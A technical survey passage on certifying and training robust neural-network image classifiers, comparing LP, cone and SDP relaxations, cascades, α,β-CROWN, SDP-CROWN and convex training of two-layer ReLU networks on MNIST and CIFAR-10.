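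The LP and cone results were also computed differently. The LP figure uses Wong and Kolter's method, which quickly computes a valid bound from the dual problem but may not reach the LP's optimum, whereas MOSEK solved the cone programs to optimality. Part of the gain may therefore come from solving the problem more exactly. Another reason to suspect this is that only 16 of 392,000 products were useful in the baseline setting. Solving the same programs without the cones would separate the two effects, but Maleki and colleagues do not report such a test. The same question applies to their small convolutional network for MNIST, where the certified share rose from 0% with the LP to 86.67% with the cones at ε = 0.01.

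### Saving the SDP for hard cases

Any relaxation that gives a negative bound proves robustness, so a verifier can try quick methods first and use the SDP only where they fail. Maleki and Adibi applied this idea to whole images, running the SDP only on images that the LP failed to certify. This cascade certifies every image that either method can certify.

Usually only a few of the nine wrong classes are difficult to rule out. For one image of an eight, Maleki and Adibi found that an SDP with some constraints left out ruled out every wrong class except the digit 2, for which its bound was 0.04. The full SDP lowered that bound to −0.18, which ruled out the 2 as well. The later method, class-optimized robust evaluation (CORE), therefore handles each class separately. It tries the LP, then the cones, then the SDP, and moves to the next class as soon as one of them gives a negative bound. If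 all three fail for any class, CORE stops and leaves the image uncertified.

Both papers also speed up the SDP by first solving it without some of its constraints. In the earlier tests, this typically cut the running time by 50 to 60% and changed the bound by less than 0.5%. On the MNIST network (see table), every cascade certified 86.15% of the images, the same share as the SDP alone.

| Method | Shortened SDP | Minutes per image |
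|---|---|---|
| SDP for every class | no | 329.0 |
| LP, then SDP, by image | yes | 168.3 |
| Cones, then SDP, by image | yes | 91.9 |
| LP, cones, then SDP, by class | no | 70.6 |
| LP, cones, then SDP, by class | yes | 45.1 |

The full SDP takes about 37 minutes per class, so 70.6 minutes equals about two SDPs per image instead of nine. Using the cones instead of the LP as the first stage nearly halved the time of the image-level cascade. These results are a stronger argument for the cones than the certified accuracy, because they show how much SDP work the cones make unnecessary. Still, 45 minutes for one small image is far too long for a test set of 10,000.

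Cascades can also make up for numerical failures. At ε = 0.25, the SDP certified 22% of the images in the earlier test and the LP certified 14%, but the cascade certified 36%. In theory, the SDP should certify every image that the LP certifies because its relaxation is tighter, but Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often failed to converge.

### Comparison with a search over cases

The program α,β-CROWN instead passes linear bounds on the hidden units through the network one layer at a time, which takes little computation and runs well on a GPU. If the final bound is too loose, it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into the cases where the unit is active and inactive, and bounds each case separately. Given enough time and memory, this search can determine whether the network is robust at any given image.

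Maleki and colleagues compared it with their cones on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had been trained to have good certified bounds, using four methods called IBP, Dual-WK, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly. The table shows some of the certified shares.

| Images | Training | ε | Cones | α,β-CROWN | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IBP | 0.1 | 88.33% | 87.33% | 88.67% |
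| MNIST | Dual-WK | 0.1 | 69.67% | 70.00% | 72.33% |
| MNIST | Dual-WK | 0.3 | 51.00% | 48.33% | 51.33% |
| MNIST | CROWN-IBP | 0.15 | 8.00% | out of memory | 32.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 39.50% | 39.50% | 39.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepPoly | 2/255 | 36.50% | 35.50% | 38.00% |

In the 18 comparisons in which both methods finished, the cone method certified more images in 14, the same number in three and fewer in one. The differences were small, at most eight images in tests of 300 MNIST images and 200 CIFAR-10 images. Both methods were often close to the PGD limit. Certified training tends to leave few unstable units, which leaves little room for either method to improve.

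The setup also limited α,β-CROWN, which ran on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory and was allowed at most 120 seconds for each property and 10,000 cases. With more time or memory, it might certify more images, whereas a fixed relaxation gives the same bound however long it runs. On MNIST, the cone method took 43 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took 40. On CIFAR-10, the cone method took 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took 120.

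The cone programs had a clear advantage in two MNIST tests at ε = 0.15, on networks trained for ε = 0.1. The larger radius makes more units unstable, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory even with smaller batches. The cone programs finished because their size is fixed, but they certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of the images. PGD attacks gave upper limits of 32% and 34%, so about a quarter of the images remained undecided in each test. All of these tests used ℓ∞ perturbations.

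### Euclidean perturbations

If the adversary can change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the constraint ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε adds one second-order cone to the LP. In an SDP, the same limit becomes a linear constraint, because the squared distance is a sum of entries of P. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) uses this SDP form.

The ranges of the hidden units should also be computed from the ball. By the dual norm, each s_j changes by at most ε‖w_j‖. If the inputs of the example network must lie in a disc of radius 1, the weighted sums lie between −√2 and √2, and the bound on z₁ + z₂ falls from 3 to 2.41. Adding the cone without tightening the ranges would leave the bound at 3, because the LP's solution x = (1, 0) already lies in the disc.

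Even with good ranges, the LP with one cone is often weak. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that solves a separate convex program for each range. On a small fully connected MNIST network with ε = 1, this version certified 9% of 200 images, while an SDP certified 53%, just below the 54% upper bound from PGD attacks. The cone describes the input ball exactly, but the triangles still treat each hidden unit separately.

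Bound propagation has a similar weakness. It finds a linear lower bound g·x + h on the margin and minimizes it over the ball, which gives g·x̄ − ε‖g‖ + h. But the usual methods choose g and h so that the bound holds over the whole box enclosing the ball. For 784 pixels, the corners of that box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g of the box method's linear bound and recomputes the constant h for the ball. For example, for −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on a disc of radius 1, the box method gives the lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1. The bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 0.71 is also valid on the disc, and it is exact at (0.71, 0.71), where the function and the bound both equal about −1.41.

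To find the constant, Chiu and colleagues write each input to the ReLU as its positive part minus its negative part. They then relax the problem to an SDP with one 3×3 matrix per unit, for the number 1 and the two parts. At most one part can be non-zero, so their product is zero. With this zero entry, each matrix splits into two 2×2 blocks, and the dual problem becomes an SOCP with constraints of the form

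λμ_i ≥ (a linear expression)².

The same λ appears for every unit because the ball limits the total change. For a fixed λ, the best μ_i has a formula, so the method searches over only one extra number per layer and needs no cone solver. For a ball centred at zero, the new constant is −ε times the ℓ2 norm of a certain vector, whereas the usual constant uses the ℓ1 norm of that vector.

The next table shows the share of 200 images that each method certified, with the time per image in brackets. β-CROWN combines bound propagation with a search over cases. The Lipschitz bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector.

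| Network | ε | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz bound | LP with one cone | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1 | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 9% (75 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 81.5% (12 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% | 10% (0.6 h) | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 42.5% (10 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 36.5% | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | too slow | 72.5% |

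SDP-CROWN came close to the PGD limit on the convolutional networks. On the fully connected network it certified far fewer images than the SDP, which took about 18 minutes per image, and also fewer than β-CROWN. The large network has 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 hidden units, far too many for an ordinary SDP. Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks so that their outputs change slowly with their inputs, which also explains why the simple Lipschitz bound did so well. They tested only Euclidean perturbations, so their results do not show whether SDP-CROWN or the sparse cones would certify more images on the same problem.

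### Training a two-layer network as a convex problem

Certification treats the weights as fixed, but training chooses them, which is a nonconvex problem even without an adversary. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is Σ_j α_j max(0, u_j·x), where u_j holds the input weights of unit j and α_j is its output weight. The unknowns α_j and u_j are multiplied together, and the ReLU has a kink where u_j·x = 0.

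In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen found a convex problem with the same optimal value. Each hidden unit is active on some training examples and inactive on the others, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Within one pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights. We can therefore give each pattern k two weight vectors, v_k for units with a positive output weight and v_k′ for units with a negative one. Let d_ik be 1 if pattern k is active on example i and 0 otherwise. The output on example i is then

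f_i = Σ_k d_ik x_i·(v_k − v_k′).

Training minimises a convex loss of these outputs plus the penalty β Σ_k (‖v_k‖ + ‖v_k′‖). Linear constraints keep each unit in its pattern by requiring x_i·v_k ≥ 0 where the pattern is active and x_i·v_k ≤ 0 where it is inactive, and likewise for v_k′. The penalty comes from the usual one on squared weights, ½β(‖u_j‖² + α_j²). Scaling u_j up and α_j down by the same factor does not change the network, and the best scaling reduces the penalty to β|α_j|‖u_j‖. Each norm needs one second-order cone of dimension d + 1, so with the hinge loss or squared loss the problem is an SOCP. If the network has enough hidden units (N + 1 always suffice), its best weights follow directly from the solution.

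The number of patterns makes the exact problem impractical. For N examples and a data matrix of rank r, the operation count of an interior-point method includes the factor (N/r)^(3r). With 1,000 examples and rank 10, this factor is 10^60. A practical version draws random vectors a and uses only the patterns they produce, where example i is active if x_i·a ≥ 0.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study this sampling and extend it to adversarial training. They prove that when the number of sampled patterns is large compared with N, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the training loss. This does not bound the distance to the true optimum, and the guarantee can be weak. In a test with 40 points in the plane, the loss hardly improved beyond 128 patterns, but the theorem gives only 50% confidence that another pattern has at most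 a 64% chance of lowering it.

For ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the robust version requires every unit to stay in its pattern whatever the adversary does. The constraint for an active example becomes

x_i·v_k ≥ ε‖v_k‖₁,

and for an inactive one x_i·v_k ≤ −ε‖v_k‖₁. The hinge loss of example i becomes

max(0, 1 − y_i f_i + ε‖Σ_k d_ik(v_k − v_k′)‖₁).

The norm differs between examples because different examples activate different units. For ℓ∞ perturbations, linear constraints can represent all the new norms. Euclidean perturbations would add one cone per example to the loss, while the pattern constraints could reuse the cones from the penalty. The robust problem gives an upper bound on the true adversarial loss because a real network's units may switch on or off under attack.

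Bai and colleagues tested robust training on 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 features, with 36 sampled patterns. The convex method reached a lower training objective than ordinary adversarial training with gradient descent, and it was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Two earlier methods, which train with an LP or SDP bound on the worst loss, had accuracies of 74.05% and 73.35% on clean images and 58.65% and 40.45% under a PGD attack.

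Reaching the global optimum of the training loss does not guarantee a better classifier. Bai and colleagues also trained networks without an adversary, using 24 sampled patterns and the squared loss, to distinguish 2s from 8s in 11,809 MNIST images.

| Training method | Time | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point solver (MOSEK) | 14,879 s | 1.1 | 70.99% |
| Tailored first-order method | 802 s | 223 | 98.90% |
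| Ordinary gradient training | 74 s | 422 | 98.86% |

The interior-point solution had by far the lowest training loss and overfitted badly. The first-order method, which solves the same convex problem, stopped after ten iterations. It was about as accurate as gradient training but took eleven times as long.

*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) reports that convex adversarial training of two-layer ReLU networks is now feasible with large amounts of data. The resulting networks were much more robust than those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They were less effective with little training data. Networks that use a polynomial in place of the ReLU still gained robustness when trained on a small random sample with hundreds or thousands of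 features. The paper describes depth as the current limit of convex adversarial training and suggests training deep networks one layer at a time.
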